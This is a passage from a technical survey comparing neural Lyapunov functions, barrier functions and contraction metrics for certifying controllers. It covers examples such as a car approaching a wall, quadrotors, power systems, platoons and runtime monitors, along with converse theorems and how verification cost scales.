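The terms u′ − π(x′) act as a time-varying command, which can break contraction when the metric varies with the state. The tracking guarantee therefore needs the stricter condition on control contraction metrics, under which the inputs do not directly change the length of a gap between trajectories. For the quadrotor, this means the metric can depend on position and velocity but not on thrust or the angles.

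The guarantee also requires that a tube around the reference, with its radius measured by the metric, fit inside the certified region. Computing the exact tube would again require searching for shortest paths, so Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simpler rule. If a ball of ordinary radius r around the reference stays inside the region, the state may start up to r√(a/b) from the reference. They trained with a = 1 and b = 50. Around a hovering reference, r can be at most 0.39, the limit on roll and pitch in radians. The rule then allows a starting error of only 0.056, or about 6 cm if the whole error is in position. The exact tube may be larger.

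The guaranteed convergence is also slow. With a rate of 0.1 per second and an overshoot factor of √50, or about 7, the bound on the gap takes about 20 seconds to fall below the initial gap.

In simulation, the controller did much better than this. Drones that started at random states in the region converged to references as complicated as a knot, though some left the certified region and came back. Harapanahalli and colleagues do not prove that the region is forward invariant, and they do not limit the inputs, so the controller could demand faster changes in thrust or angle than a real drone can make. They leave both problems for future work.

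### When a valid metric fails its check

A valid metric can still fail a grid check if its margin is too small. In Preciado's polynomial experiments with matched margins, 19 of 20 runs succeeded on a fine grid of 2,001 × 2,001 points and none on a coarse grid of 121 × 121. The system is

dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁²

on the square where both states lie between −2 and 2, with a required rate of 0.4.

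The certified metrics had a median Lipschitz constant of 8.6. A metric with that constant needs a margin of about 0.2 on the coarse grid and about 0.012 on the fine grid.

In the failed runs on the coarse grid, the Lipschitz constant rose by a factor of up to 9.9 million, and the required margin became larger than the slack that training could achieve.

Scaling can cause a similar failure. If M becomes 10M, the slack and the Lipschitz constant both grow tenfold, so the metric is no closer to passing the grid check but meets a fixed training margin more easily. Preciado therefore divides the slack by the trace of M, which makes it independent of scale. The division made no visible difference on the fine grid. Without it, all 20 runs succeeded with either the fixed or the matched margin. With it, 20 succeeded with the fixed margin and 19 with the matched one.

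Those metrics were built from polynomials. Preciado also trained a small neural metric with six tanh units on the same system. Its median Lipschitz constant was 413, about 48 times as high as for the polynomial metrics. On a grid of 8,001 × 8,001 points (64 million), 13 of 20 runs succeeded. Only one of these 13 metrics also passed on the 2,001 × 2,001 grid. The two studies used different settings and bounds, and part of the difference may come from looser bounds, so the networks may not vary 48 times as sharply.

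Splitting the region into boxes needs no Lipschitz constant and is much faster than checking a grid. Preciado rechecked three of the polynomial metrics this way. The proofs needed between 47 and 121 boxes and took at most 0.12 seconds, compared with about three seconds on the grid. For a system with three states, however, only 11 of 20 runs produced a proof. The other nine reached the limit of 12,000 boxes.

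### Does the metric have to vary with the state?

Preciado's polynomial system doesn't need a network, or even a metric that varies. The constant matrix M with 12 and 1 on its diagonal is enough. At a rate of 0.4, the matrix that has to be negative definite is

| | |
|---|---|
| −14.4 | 2x₁ |
| 2x₁ | −1.2 |

The matrix has negative diagonal entries, and its determinant is 17.28 − 4x₁², which is at least 1.28 on the square. This short calculation proves contraction. The overshoot factor is √12, or about 3.5, compared with 5.0 to 9.3 for the certified polynomial metrics obtained by training.

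A simple test shows when a constant metric cannot work. If it satisfies the contraction inequality at a state, then the Jacobian at that state, taken alone, must describe a stable linear system. The Jacobian of Preciado's system passes everywhere, since both its eigenvalues are −1. The polynomial system in the comparison by Li and colleagues is

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −2x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂,

and its Jacobian is unstable wherever |x₁| exceeds √2, or about 1.41. The system's other rest points are at about ±2.45, so there is a lot of room in which only a varying metric could prove contraction. Passing the test does not guarantee that a constant metric exists, because one matrix has to work for all the Jacobians at once. The search for that matrix is convex, so it is a cheap baseline to run before training a network. The quadrotor experiment by Harapanahalli and colleagues has no such baseline.

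Preciado made the comparison on a more physical system, the two-machine power model that Fitzsimmons and Liu used, whose states are the deviations in the angle and speed between two generators. Preciado ran three training methods 20 times each on square regions of three sizes. One used an adaptation of Fitzsimmons and Liu's loss, and the other two used Preciado's own loss, with and without extra training points from failed checks.

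| Half-width of the square | Preciado's loss with extra points | Preciado's loss without extra points | Adapted Fitzsimmons and Liu loss | One constant matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | Proved |
| 0.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Failed |
| 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Failed |

The learned metrics succeeded only where the constant matrix also did. With a verification budget eight times as large, two more metrics passed at the middle size, both trained with extra points. At the largest size, no constant metric can work because the Jacobian becomes unstable once the angle exceeds 0.52 radians, and none of the networks passed. These failures don't show that no metric exists. Preciado also did not tune the losses separately or reproduce Fitzsimmons and Liu's full method.

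Li and colleagues certified a discrete-time version of the same model on its whole Lyapunov region, but that region is a sublevel set, so they did not have to cover the corners of a square. The squares are not forward invariant, so Preciado uses the model's energy to find a forward-invariant set inside each one. Friction makes the energy fall at a rate of half the squared speed deviation, so no trajectory can leave a sublevel set of the energy that lies inside the square. In the smallest square this set is also convex, so each certificate there proves that any two trajectories starting in the set converge to each other.

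## Which kind of certificate covers the most states?

For a fixed closed-loop system with a target state, a barrier function can certify at least as many states as a Lyapunov function, which can certify at least as many as a contraction metric. In theory the differences are often tiny. For dx/dt = −x + x³, a barrier function can cover the closed interval from −1 to 1, a Lyapunov function can cover all of it except the two end points, and a contraction metric with finite bounds can cover any closed interval strictly inside it. Published regions differ by much more, mostly because researchers search different sets of functions and check them with different software.

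### From Lyapunov function to barrier function

Any certified sublevel set V ≤ c of a Lyapunov function gives a barrier function h = c − V, as noted earlier. The barrier condition can also hold outside the set. Suppose dV/dt ≤ −βV there, for some β > 0. Then, where V > c,

dh/dt = −dV/dt ≥ βV ≥ β(V − c) = −βh,

which is the barrier condition with α = β. Each value of c gives another barrier function, so one Lyapunov function supplies a whole family, as Dawson and colleagues point out.

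The reverse conversion, V = c − h, usually fails, because h may fall or stay constant inside the safe set. For example, a system may turn around the origin at one radian per second while its distance r from the origin changes at the rate r(1 − r²). With h = 4 − r², the derivative is dh/dt = 2r²(r² − 1). At the edge, r = 2, h rises at a rate of 24. Inside the unit circle, h falls at a rate of at most 0.5 but is at least 3, so the barrier condition holds with α = 1. The disc of radius 2 is therefore forward invariant. But every trajectory that starts away from the origin approaches the circle r = 1 and keeps moving around it, so the disc has no stable equilibrium for a Lyapunov function to certify.

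If the barrier condition also holds in a neighbourhood of the safe set, h yields a Lyapunov function for the set as a whole. Liu (2020) explains the conversion in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, setting V to 0 inside the set and −h outside it. Outside the set, dV/dt ≤ −αV, but V gives no information about behaviour inside it.

Liu also proves a converse. If trajectories from a set of starting states avoid the unsafe states even under a disturbance of size δ, then under mild technical assumptions a barrier function exists that tolerates any smaller disturbance. It has the form c − V, where V is a Lyapunov function for the closure of the set of states that the disturbed system can reach. For example, take dx/dt = −x with starting states between −0.1 and 0.1 and disturbances of up to 0.2. The reachable states lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Under a disturbance of at most 0.1,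 states outside that interval move back toward it (at 0.3, the speed is at least 0.2), so the squared distance to the interval works as V.

For some systems, a barrier can cover everything while a Lyapunov function covers nothing. A standard model of vehicles that cannot slide sideways is

dx₁/dt = u₁, dx₂/dt = u₂, dx₃/dt = x₂u₁ − x₁u₂.

In 1983 Roger Brockett proved that a continuous controller can make a point asymptotically stable only if the system can produce every sufficiently small velocity. This system cannot produce the velocity (0, 0, ε), because that requires u₁ = u₂ = 0, which makes the third component zero too. No Lyapunov function can therefore certify convergence to a point under a continuous controller. But when both inputs are zero, the state stays where it is, so every set is forward invariant.

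de Sa and Ames (2026), in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, show that safety in such systems has limits too. If the safe set is a ball, no barrier function satisfies the strict version of the condition, which requires some input to push the state inwards at every point of the edge. At the top of the ball, both inputs move the state only horizontally.

A control barrier function can even certify a set that no continuous controller keeps invariant. In de Sa and Ames's example, the system is dx/dt = x + u in the plane, and the input u must have length 1. The function h = 1 − ‖x‖² satisfies the barrier condition on the unit disc, and at each edge point x the only input that keeps the state in the disc is u = −x. As the state goes once round the edge, the input must therefore go once round the circle of permitted inputs. No continuous controller on the whole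 disc can do this, because shrinking the loop of states to the centre would shrink the loop of inputs to a point without leaving the circle, which is impossible. Ordinary neural controllers are continuous, so none can keep this disc invariant.

### From contraction metric to Lyapunov function

An equilibrium x* is itself a trajectory, so in a contracting region the other trajectories converge to it. Let d(x) be the length, measured by the metric M, of the shortest path from x* to x. If the metric contracts at rate λ, then V = d² satisfies

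V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−2λt) V(x(0)),

provided that the shortest path stays in the region where M satisfies the contraction inequality. It does so for every state with d(x) ≤ r if that whole set is bounded and lies inside the region. V is then a Lyapunov function there, except that it may lack a gradient at states with two shortest paths to x*. If M is constant, V is the quadratic function (x − x*)ᵀM(x − x*).

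For dx/dt = −x + x³, the metric M = (1 − x²)^(−3) gives d = |x|/√(1 − x²) and so

V = x²/(1 − x²), with dV/dt = −2V

on the whole interval (−1, 1). Dividing this V by 1 + V gives x², the Lyapunov function used for this system from the start.

Another conversion uses V = FᵀMF, which requires neither a shortest path nor the position of the equilibrium. Along a trajectory, the velocity F changes at the rate JF, following the same equation as a small gap between neighbouring trajectories, so V also falls at rate 2λ. It is zero only at rest points. In the running example, it again gives x²/(1 − x²). Giesl, Hafstein and Mehrabinezhad (2019) state in *Computation and verification of contraction metrics for exponentially stable equilibria* that if a metric contracts on a closed, bounded, connected and forward invariant set, the set contains exactly one equilibrium and lies entirely in its region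 of attraction.

A Lyapunov function does not directly provide a contraction metric, because neighbouring trajectories can move apart while both approach the target. Sometimes no such metric exists. For the system dx/dt = −x³, the Lyapunov function V = x² covers every state, but no contraction metric covers any region that contains the target, x = 0, because convergence near it is slower than exponential. The Jacobian and the velocity are both zero at the target, so the left side of the contraction inequality is zero, but it must be at most −2λM, which is negative.

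### What the converse theorems guarantee

A converse theorem proves that a system with a given property has a certificate for it. If the target is asymptotically stable and the closed loop has unique trajectories, a smooth Lyapunov function with closed, bounded sublevel sets exists on the entire region of attraction. Every closed, bounded part of that region therefore lies inside some certified sublevel set. Zubov's equation describes such functions.

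Obstacles do not change this conclusion much. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020) proves that a smooth Lyapunov function exists on the whole set of states from which the system converges while avoiding the unsafe states. The paper criticises an older definition that requires the edge of the unsafe set to lie on a single level curve of V, which restricts V much more than requiring only that it keep trajectories out of the unsafe set.

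For barrier functions, the converse described earlier assumes that h has a nonzero gradient on the edge of the safe set. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) gives a weaker condition that is necessary and sufficient for invariance without this assumption.

For contraction, Giesl, Hafstein and Kawan (2022), in *Review on Contraction Analysis and Computation of Contraction Metrics*, collect three existence results for an exponentially stable equilibrium. One gives a metric on any closed, bounded part of the region of attraction. Another gives a metric on the whole region whose rate comes as close as desired to the system's own rate of convergence. The third gives a metric that is as smooth as the system and has an explicit formula:

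δᵀM(x)δ = ∫₀^∞ ‖δ(t)‖² dt,

where δ(t) is the gap that starts as δ next to the trajectory from x. In words, M adds up the squared gap over its whole future, much as Zubov's function adds up the distance to the target. As time passes, less of that future remains, so the measured quantity falls at the rate ‖δ‖². Wherever M ≤ bI, this is contraction at a rate of at least 1/(2b).

For the running example, the integral works out to

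M = (2 − x²)/(4(1 − x²)²).

Within 0.9 of the target, M ranges from 0.5 to 8.24. Its guaranteed rate is only 0.061, compared with 1 for the earlier metric, but its overshoot factor is 4.1 instead of 12.1. Both metrics cover the same states and differ only in their bounds.

For a smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium, a contraction metric can therefore cover any closed, bounded part of the region of attraction that a Lyapunov function can. However, the theorem with the explicit formula requires a system with at least two continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU controllers. Time-varying systems on unbounded regions can also behave differently. Giesl, Hafstein and Kawan mention a two-state system whose solutions all spiral into one bounded solution, but at different angular speeds, so pairs of solutions do not converge uniformly. A control contraction metric must work for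 every reference trajectory, which is a stronger requirement than convergence to one target. Manchester and Slotine give a system that has a Lyapunov function but no such metric.

### Three places where states get lost

A certified region can be too small for three reasons. The property may be stricter than the user needs, such as convergence when the user needs only safety. The search may miss a larger region because the certificate has a fixed shape, the controller is too simple or training stops at a poor solution. The verifier's bounds may also be too loose to prove a true condition.

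Changing one of the three while keeping the others the same can show which reason applies. The table sorts the main gaps from the earlier sections this way.

| Comparison | Smaller result | Larger result | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, Lyapunov or barrier function | −1 < x < 1 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | Property |
| Running example, constant or varying metric | Up to 0.577 from the target | Up to 1 | Functions searched |
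| Two-machine power system, constant or neural metric | 31.3% | 100% | Functions searched |
| PID controller, quadratic V or simulated convergence | 88.4% | 99.48% | Functions searched |
| Cartpole, earlier or two-stage training | Volume 0.93 | Volume 306.1 | Functions searched |
| Planar quadrotor barrier, CROWN or LightCROWN | 37.5% of boxes | 92.8% of boxes | Verifier |
| Polynomial metrics, coarse or fine grid | 0 of 20 runs | 19 of 20 runs | Verifier |

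In some cases, more than one factor limits the certified region. For the planar quadrotor, the adversarial search supported a region up to V = 0.89, while a proof of invariance reached only V = 0.2. The verifier explains part of that gap, but the search may also have missed real violations. For the iron-ball controller, the shape of V and the size of the target domain both limit the region. In Meng and Liu's tests with obstacles, small errors in the trained network leave a thin layer at the edge unproven. The 6 cm starting error for the contracting quadrotor comes mostly from a simplified rule for the tube around the reference, so it counts as verifier slack.

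The discrete-time experiments by Li and colleagues offer the most direct comparison between contraction metrics and Lyapunov functions. Their neural metrics covered between 88.6% and 100% of the regions that Lyapunov functions had already certified. Requiring all pairs of trajectories to converge therefore shrank the certified region by at most 11.4% on these four systems, and even that loss may be due to training or verification. The metrics could not have covered a larger region than the Lyapunov functions, because Li and colleagues searched for them only inside the Lyapunov regions.

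More computation can reduce the second and third kinds of loss, but not the first. Giesl, Hafstein and Mehrabinezhad prove this for contraction metrics, using a method that solves an equation for M at a set of points, interpolates the result linearly over a mesh, and checks finitely many inequalities at the corners of the mesh. For a sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium, the method always constructs and verifies a metric once the points are dense enough and the mesh is fine enough. Preciado's grid check also succeeds on a fine enough grid if the metric has a uniform margin.

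### The car's Lyapunov set

The car that approaches a wall, with distance p, speed v and the same ±5 m/s² limit on its acceleration u, shows how the three kinds of loss combine. Suppose it should come to rest 10 m from the wall, and the controller is

u = 0.25(p − 10) − v.

Take V = 0.25(p − 10)² + v². Since dp/dt = −v and dv/dt = u,

dV/dt = −0.5(p − 10)v + 2v(0.25(p − 10) − v) = −2v².

This is zero whenever the car is stationary, so V does not strictly decrease everywhere. But a car stopped anywhere except at 10 m receives a nonzero input and starts to move at once, so V cannot level off above zero. LaSalle's invariance principle makes this argument a proof of convergence.

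The proof applies only while the controller's output stays within its limits. On the ellipse V = ρ, the largest output is √(1.25ρ), which reaches the limit of 5 when ρ = 20, so the certified set is V ≤ 20. This set includes speeds up to about 4.5 m/s and distances from 1.1 m to 18.9 m. The barrier function based on braking distance allows a speed of 10 m/s at a distance of 10 m. Between 1.1 m and 18.9 m, the ellipse contains about 37% of the approaching states that the barrier function allows.

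Requiring convergence causes none of this loss, because from any state the barrier accepts, the car can brake fully, stop before the wall, and then drive slowly to the 10 m mark. The table lists the causes of the lost speed.

| Setup | Highest approach speed at 10 m |
|---|---|
| Quadratic V, linear controller kept within its limits | 4.5 m/s |
| Same V, controller output clipped to ±5 | 5 m/s |
| Clipped controller, actual behaviour | About 9.9 m/s |
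| Best permitted controller, which is also the barrier's limit | 10 m/s |

When the output is clipped, V still never rises while the car is within 10 m of its target, so the set can grow until it touches the wall at V = 25. This raises the certified speed to only 5 m/s, because the set is an ellipse centred on the target and the nearest constraint, here the wall, limits its size in every direction. Solving the clipped car's motion exactly shows that it avoids the wall at speeds up to about 9.9 m/s and then settles at 10 m. The quadratic shape of V therefore accounts for nearly all the gap, and the linear controller for the rest. By the converse theorem with safety constraints, a function of another shape could cover almost all the states that the clipped controller handles.

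A contraction metric covers the original ellipse equally well. The closed loop is linear there, with both eigenvalues at −0.5, so a constant metric proves that any two trajectories in the ellipse converge to each other.

The barrier certifies a larger set but gives a weaker guarantee, because it doesn't require the car to settle at a fixed distance. For example, a car that moves back and forth between 5 m and 15 m forever satisfies the barrier condition if it moves slowly enough.

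### Are Lyapunov certificates inherently more conservative?

Ames and colleagues call Lyapunov-like safety conditions too strong because they make every level set invariant, when safety requires this only of the outermost one. This is a sound argument about the inputs a controller may use. At 5 m from the wall and 1 m/s, the car could stop in 10 cm, and the barrier with α = 1 allows any acceleration. Requiring the quadratic V not to rise gives u ≤ 0.25(p − 10), so the car must brake at 1.25 m/s² or harder. A Lyapunov condition in a safety filter would therefore interfere with the network much more often than a barrier condition.

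A Lyapunov function can certify nearly as many states as a barrier function if a controller can bring every safe state to the target, as in the car's case. A small Lyapunov region then suggests a limitation in the shape of V, the training or the verifier. A Lyapunov function must certify fewer states when safe motion has no resting point, as with a drone on patrol or a system that settles into a cycle. The same is true when a continuous controller can keep the system still but cannot steer it to a chosen state, as in the model of a vehicle that cannot slide sideways.

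In practice, a barrier function often covers more states than a quadratic Lyapunov function, because it can follow constraints such as walls and speed limits directly, and these rarely form an ellipse around the target. A neural Lyapunov function can also bend around the constraints, but the verifier must then prove that it decreases throughout the set, which is more to prove than a barrier function's condition on the boundary.

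## Which kind of certificate scales to larger systems?

Every certificate becomes harder to verify as the number of states, n, grows, but some kinds start from a much simpler expression than others.

| Condition | Input variables | Quantity to bound | Partial derivatives for ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov or barrier, discrete time | n | One number | None |
| Lyapunov or barrier, continuous time | n | One number, a sum of n products | 10 |
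| Contraction, discrete time | 2n | One number | None |
| Contraction, continuous time | n | Largest eigenvalue of an n × n matrix | 650 |

The discrete-time conditions need no derivatives, which makes them easier to bound, although contraction then involves pairs of states.

Continuous-time contraction requires the most computation. With ten states, the symmetric matrix M has 55 distinct entries, and its rate of change involves ten partial derivatives of each. The Jacobian adds another 100 entries, which include the controller's derivatives. The Lyapunov and barrier conditions use the controller's output but not its derivatives.

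Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary of the safe set, so a verifier checking a barrier function can skip the interior. This advantage fades as systems grow. If the safe set is a box cut into ten slices along each axis, 36% of the cells touch the boundary with two states, 74% with six, and 93% with twelve.

### How fast the cost grows

The growth is clearest in grid checks. Suppose each of the n state variables runs from −B to B, and the condition holds with slack s and has Lipschitz constant L. A grid is fine enough if it has 1 + B√n · L/s points along each axis, or that number to the power n in total. Preciado's estimate, mentioned earlier, uses this formula with s/L = 0.0057, the median for 19 certified metrics of a two-state system with B = 2. It gives about 2.5 × 10⁵ points for two states, 2.4 × 10¹¹ for four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ for six.

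The counts for four and six states are extrapolations. The ratio varied from 0.0016 to 0.0145 among the 19 metrics, which would put the four-state count between 6 billion and 35 trillion. At a billion points per second, checking the median six-state grid would take 13 years. The formula is not specific to contraction, so the counts for checking Lyapunov and barrier conditions on a grid have the same exponent n, each with its own ratio.

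Tighter bounds reduce the exponent in the number of boxes. If the error of a bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the box, proving a condition with a margin of 0.001 takes boxes about 0.001 wide, or roughly 10¹⁸ boxes for a six-dimensional region one unit wide. If the error shrinks with the square of the width, about 10⁹ boxes 0.03 wide are enough. Wei and colleagues bound the higher derivatives of V for this reason, and note that dReal uses only the ranges of functions. Splitting only the difficult boxes saves more, although Preciado warns that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

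Continuous-time contraction requires additional computation inside each box. The corner test that Harapanahalli and colleagues use needs 2ⁿ eigenvalue computations for n states, which is 1,024 for ten states and about a million for twenty. With their 100 boxes, checking the quadrotor's contraction inequality once takes 102,400 eigenvalue computations. Davydov's earlier test needs only one per box, but it rejects some valid matrices, so it may need more boxes.

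Gao and colleagues showed that dReal's relaxed problem is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions, and Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A method that was fast on every instance of either problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and none is known. These results do not prove that checking time must grow exponentially with n, and the exponential counts above apply only to particular methods.

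### The largest proofs

The largest complete proofs for neural barrier functions on a system without special structure are for a six-state model of one satellite approaching another. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) ran the SEEV verifier on barriers for this system in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. SEEV verified a network with two hidden layers of eight units in 50 seconds and one with four such layers in 253 seconds.

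The table sets these proofs beside the largest of the other kinds in the studies discussed so far, as of late 2026.

| Certificate | System | What the proof establishes | What it leaves open | Proof by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov, continuous time | Cartpole, 4 states | Every trajectory from the region enters a small set around the target and stays there | Convergence inside the small set | Li and colleagues |
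| Lyapunov, continuous time | Planar quadrotor, 6 states | No trajectory leaves the set | Convergence to the target | Li and colleagues |
| Lyapunov, discrete time | Planar quadrotor, 6 states | Convergence towards the target, from a much smaller region | Motion between time steps | Shi and colleagues |
| Lyapunov, no controller | Epidemic model, 10 states | V decreases throughout the box | Any system with a controller | Yarbrough and colleagues |
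| Barrier, continuous time | Satellite, 6 states | The barrier condition holds along the whole edge of the safe set | The nonlinear part of the orbital motion | Henzinger and colleagues |
| Contraction, discrete time | Pendulum, 2 states | All trajectories from an invariant region converge to each other | Motion between time steps | Li and colleagues' discrete-time study |
| Contraction, continuous time | Quadrotor, 10 states | Gaps between neighbouring trajectories shrink while they stay in the region | Whether trajectories stay there, and limits on the inputs | Harapanahalli and colleagues |

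These proofs cannot be ranked by number of states alone because they guarantee different things. The cartpole proof shows that the controller brings the system from every state in a stated region to the neighbourhood of the target, with a force the motor can supply. The quadrotor proof is for a system with six more states, but it does not show that the drone stays in the region the proof covers or that its motors can deliver the inputs.

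The proof was also easier because only three of the quadrotor model's ten states enter its equations nonlinearly. Contraction helps too, because its inequality can hold with a margin at the target, whereas box-based Lyapunov proofs usually have to exclude a region around it.

### When one corner of the box is enough

Certificates have been proved valid for much larger systems that have a special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports formally valid neural barrier certificates for a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. These systems are monotone, which means that if one state is at least as large as another in every variable, it remains so after each time step. In the traffic network, for example, having more cars on the road now never leads to fewer cars later.

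The method also assumes that a state remains unsafe if any of its coordinates increases. Suppose two road sections have traffic x and y, and one time step changes these to 0.5x + 0.25y and 0.25x + 0.5y. A section is unsafe if its traffic exceeds 1. Of all the states with x and y between 0 and 1, the corner (1, 1) leads to the heaviest traffic at the next step, which is (0.75, 0.75). This calculation proves that no trajectory starting in the square leaves it. With 1,000 state variables, checking one corner is still enough, although the box has about 10³⁰¹ corners.

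For safe sets of other shapes, the program trains a network that is monotone by construction and checks finitely many places along the edge of the network's safe set. The number of simulator runs grows in proportion to n under mild assumptions about how the program divides the edge. The search can be limited to monotone certificates because the paper proves that such systems are robustly safe if and only if a monotone certificate exists.

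Most of the machines in the table are not monotone in their usual coordinates. A motor that holds a pendulum upright pushes back harder the further right the pendulum leans. If two pendulums have the same velocity, the one further to the right soon moves left faster, which breaks the order. The 13,659-state result is therefore evidence about a particular kind of network, not about robots.

### Certificates for many agents

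Certificates can also scale to large groups of similar agents, because each agent interacts with only a few others. GCBF+ (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph control barrier function that depends on an agent's own state and those of its neighbours, so it does not need more inputs as the group grows. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) object that GCBF+ lacks formal verification and does not account for cooperation.

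They give each agent a Lyapunov function for reaching its goal and a barrier function for avoiding collisions, and let neighbours appear in the conditions. For two agents, the Lyapunov conditions might be

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

V₁ may rise temporarily if the second agent is still far from its goal. But adding the two inequalities shows that V₁ + V₂ falls at a rate of at least V₁ + V₂, so both agents converge. With more agents, the coefficients form a matrix, and the proof requires all its eigenvalues to have negative real parts. The verifier checks one agent's conditions at a time, so each query stays small.

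Zhou and colleagues tested this on a platoon, where each vehicle's state is its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. Training and verification took 2,223 seconds on average for three vehicles and 7,207 for six, and did not finish for 30 or 300. They then reused the three-vehicle controllers and certificates in platoons of 30 and 300, without further training or verification.

Their theorem does not quite justify this step. It assumes that every agent in the new system corresponds to a different agent in the verified one, which is impossible when the new system is larger. If several vehicles could correspond to the same verified vehicle, each vehicle's inequality would still carry over, but the matrix would have to be checked again.

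Suppose each vehicle's own coefficient is −2 and the vehicles directly ahead and behind contribute 1.2 each. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these coefficients is −0.30 for three vehicles and +0.08 for five, so the proof for three does not extend to five. If each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead, the matrix is triangular, so every eigenvalue is −2 and the proof extends to any number of vehicles. Whether a certificate for a few agents covers hundreds therefore depends on how the agents influence each other.

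The certified controller had a tracking error of 0.429, compared with 0.384 for the original reinforcement-learning controller, and a slightly longer average time to collision (27.9 against 27.4). Certificates without cooperation gave a shorter time to collision (24.0) and a similar tracking error (0.435). Cooperation therefore mainly improved the safety margin.

### Checking the certificate while the system runs

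Most of the computation in a proof over the whole state space goes to states the system will never visit. Henzinger and colleagues instead check the certificate during operation, and only on states the system could reach next. Their monitor uses the current state and input limits to compute a set containing every state the system can reach within a chosen time.

If that set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for that long, whatever the controller does. Otherwise the monitor finds the linear pieces of the ReLU barrier along the edge of the safe set and checks the barrier condition on the pieces within reach. If a check fails, a backup controller can take over.

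A grid with 100 points per axis has 10¹² points in six dimensions, while a similar grid along a single trajectory needs about 100. The monitor reduces the number of points by less, because it has to cover every state the system might reach, and this set grows with a longer time horizon.

In the satellite test, the controller acted every 0.1 seconds, and the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when checking 20 seconds ahead. SEEV had run for two hours on one barrier, with eight layers of 16 units, without returning an answer. The monitor found violations of its conditions in 5 of 323 simulated runs when checking four seconds ahead, and in 164 when checking 20 seconds ahead.

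The guarantee covers only the period that the monitor checks ahead, and every check must finish before the next observation. The published times are averages, so they do not show that the slowest check would meet this deadline. To give two seconds' warning with observations every 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to check 2.2 seconds ahead. The system also needs a backup controller that can still prevent an accident when the warning comes, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may come too late near the edge of the safe set.

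### Statistical certificates

Some researchers settle for a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof for every state. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes work by Rickard and colleagues, who replace the SMT solver with statistics on the same samples that trained the certificate. Such guarantees are "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high confidence, the certificate has only a small probability of failing, but the failures may be anywhere.

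*SCORE* estimates the maximum of dV/dt over the region, rather than its value at a typical state. The program runs many noisy gradient searches for high values of dV/dt, divides the results into groups and keeps the highest value from each group. It then fits a distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima and uses that limit as its estimate of the true maximum. The program accepts V if the distribution fits the data and the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval is below zero.

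On a two-state Van der Pol oscillator, a sum-of-squares proof certified 95% of the true region of attraction. With the same V, the more conservative statistical test accepted 83%. With the simpler V that *SCORE* itself trains, the test accepted 37%.

In its main result, the method certified a system with 500 states at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. Within the same ten-minute limit, sum-of-squares programming reached 20 states and the best combination of a neural Lyapunov function and an SMT solver reached ten. The confidence level holds only if the searches have explored the region thoroughly, and the paper states that finite runs cannot establish this in general.

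The estimate also becomes more sensitive to fitting errors as the number of states n grows. If dV/dt has an ordinary rounded peak, the upper limit should in theory lie n/2 scale units above the centre of the fitted distribution, where a scale unit measures the spread of the group maxima. That distance is one unit for two states and 250 units for 500 states, so a small error in the fitted shape can move the estimated limit a long way.

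The 500-state system is also linear. Every stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function, and checking one takes a single eigenvalue computation on a 500 × 500 matrix. The test shows that the program can handle a system of this size, but it does not yet show that the program can certify large nonlinear systems that exact methods cannot.

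## Which benchmarks have the comparisons used?

Most tests of learned certificates use a small group of simulated machines. The table lists nine that recur, with the task and the measure researchers reported for each kind of certificate. The barrier column includes functions that combine a barrier with a Lyapunov function. The entries are examples, so an empty cell does not mean nobody has tested that combination.

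| System | States | Lyapunov | Barrier or combined | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Settle at rest: volume of the region | | Trajectories converge: share of the Lyapunov region |
| Double integrator | 2 | Bring a point mass to rest: volume | | |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Balance upright: volume, proof time | Stay in the safe set: share of boxes proved | Trajectories converge: share of the Lyapunov region, or size of a rectangle |
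| Path tracking | 2 | Steer a vehicle along a path: volume | | |
| Cartpole | 4 | Balance the pole: volume | Keep the cart near the centre: proof time | |
| Planar vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | Hover: volume | | Follow a reference: tracking error |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Hover: volume | Stay in the safe set: share of boxes proved. Fly among obstacles: share of runs without a collision | |
| 3D quadrotor | 9, 10 or 12 | Hover: volume, supported by simulation | Fly near the ground: share of safe runs, computing time per step | Follow a reference: tracking error |
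| Spacecraft | 4 or 6 | | Approach another craft: share of safe runs, proof time | Fly between obstacles: distance from the planned path |

Only the pendulum and the 3D quadrotor have an entry in every column, and those entries come from different studies. The quadrotor studies also use different models, with twelve states for the Lyapunov result, nine for the combined function, and nine and ten for the contraction results.

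None of the studies used for the table applies all three kinds of certificate to one system under the same limits. The closest is the 2025 discrete-time work by Li, Zhong and colleagues, which certifies the same systems first with a Lyapunov function and then with a contraction metric.

### The verification contest

The annual neural network verification contest has the most controlled tests, because the organisers run every tool on the same networks, with the same time limits and on machines of equal cost. But the tools receive finished certificates, so the contest compares verifiers, not kinds of certificate.

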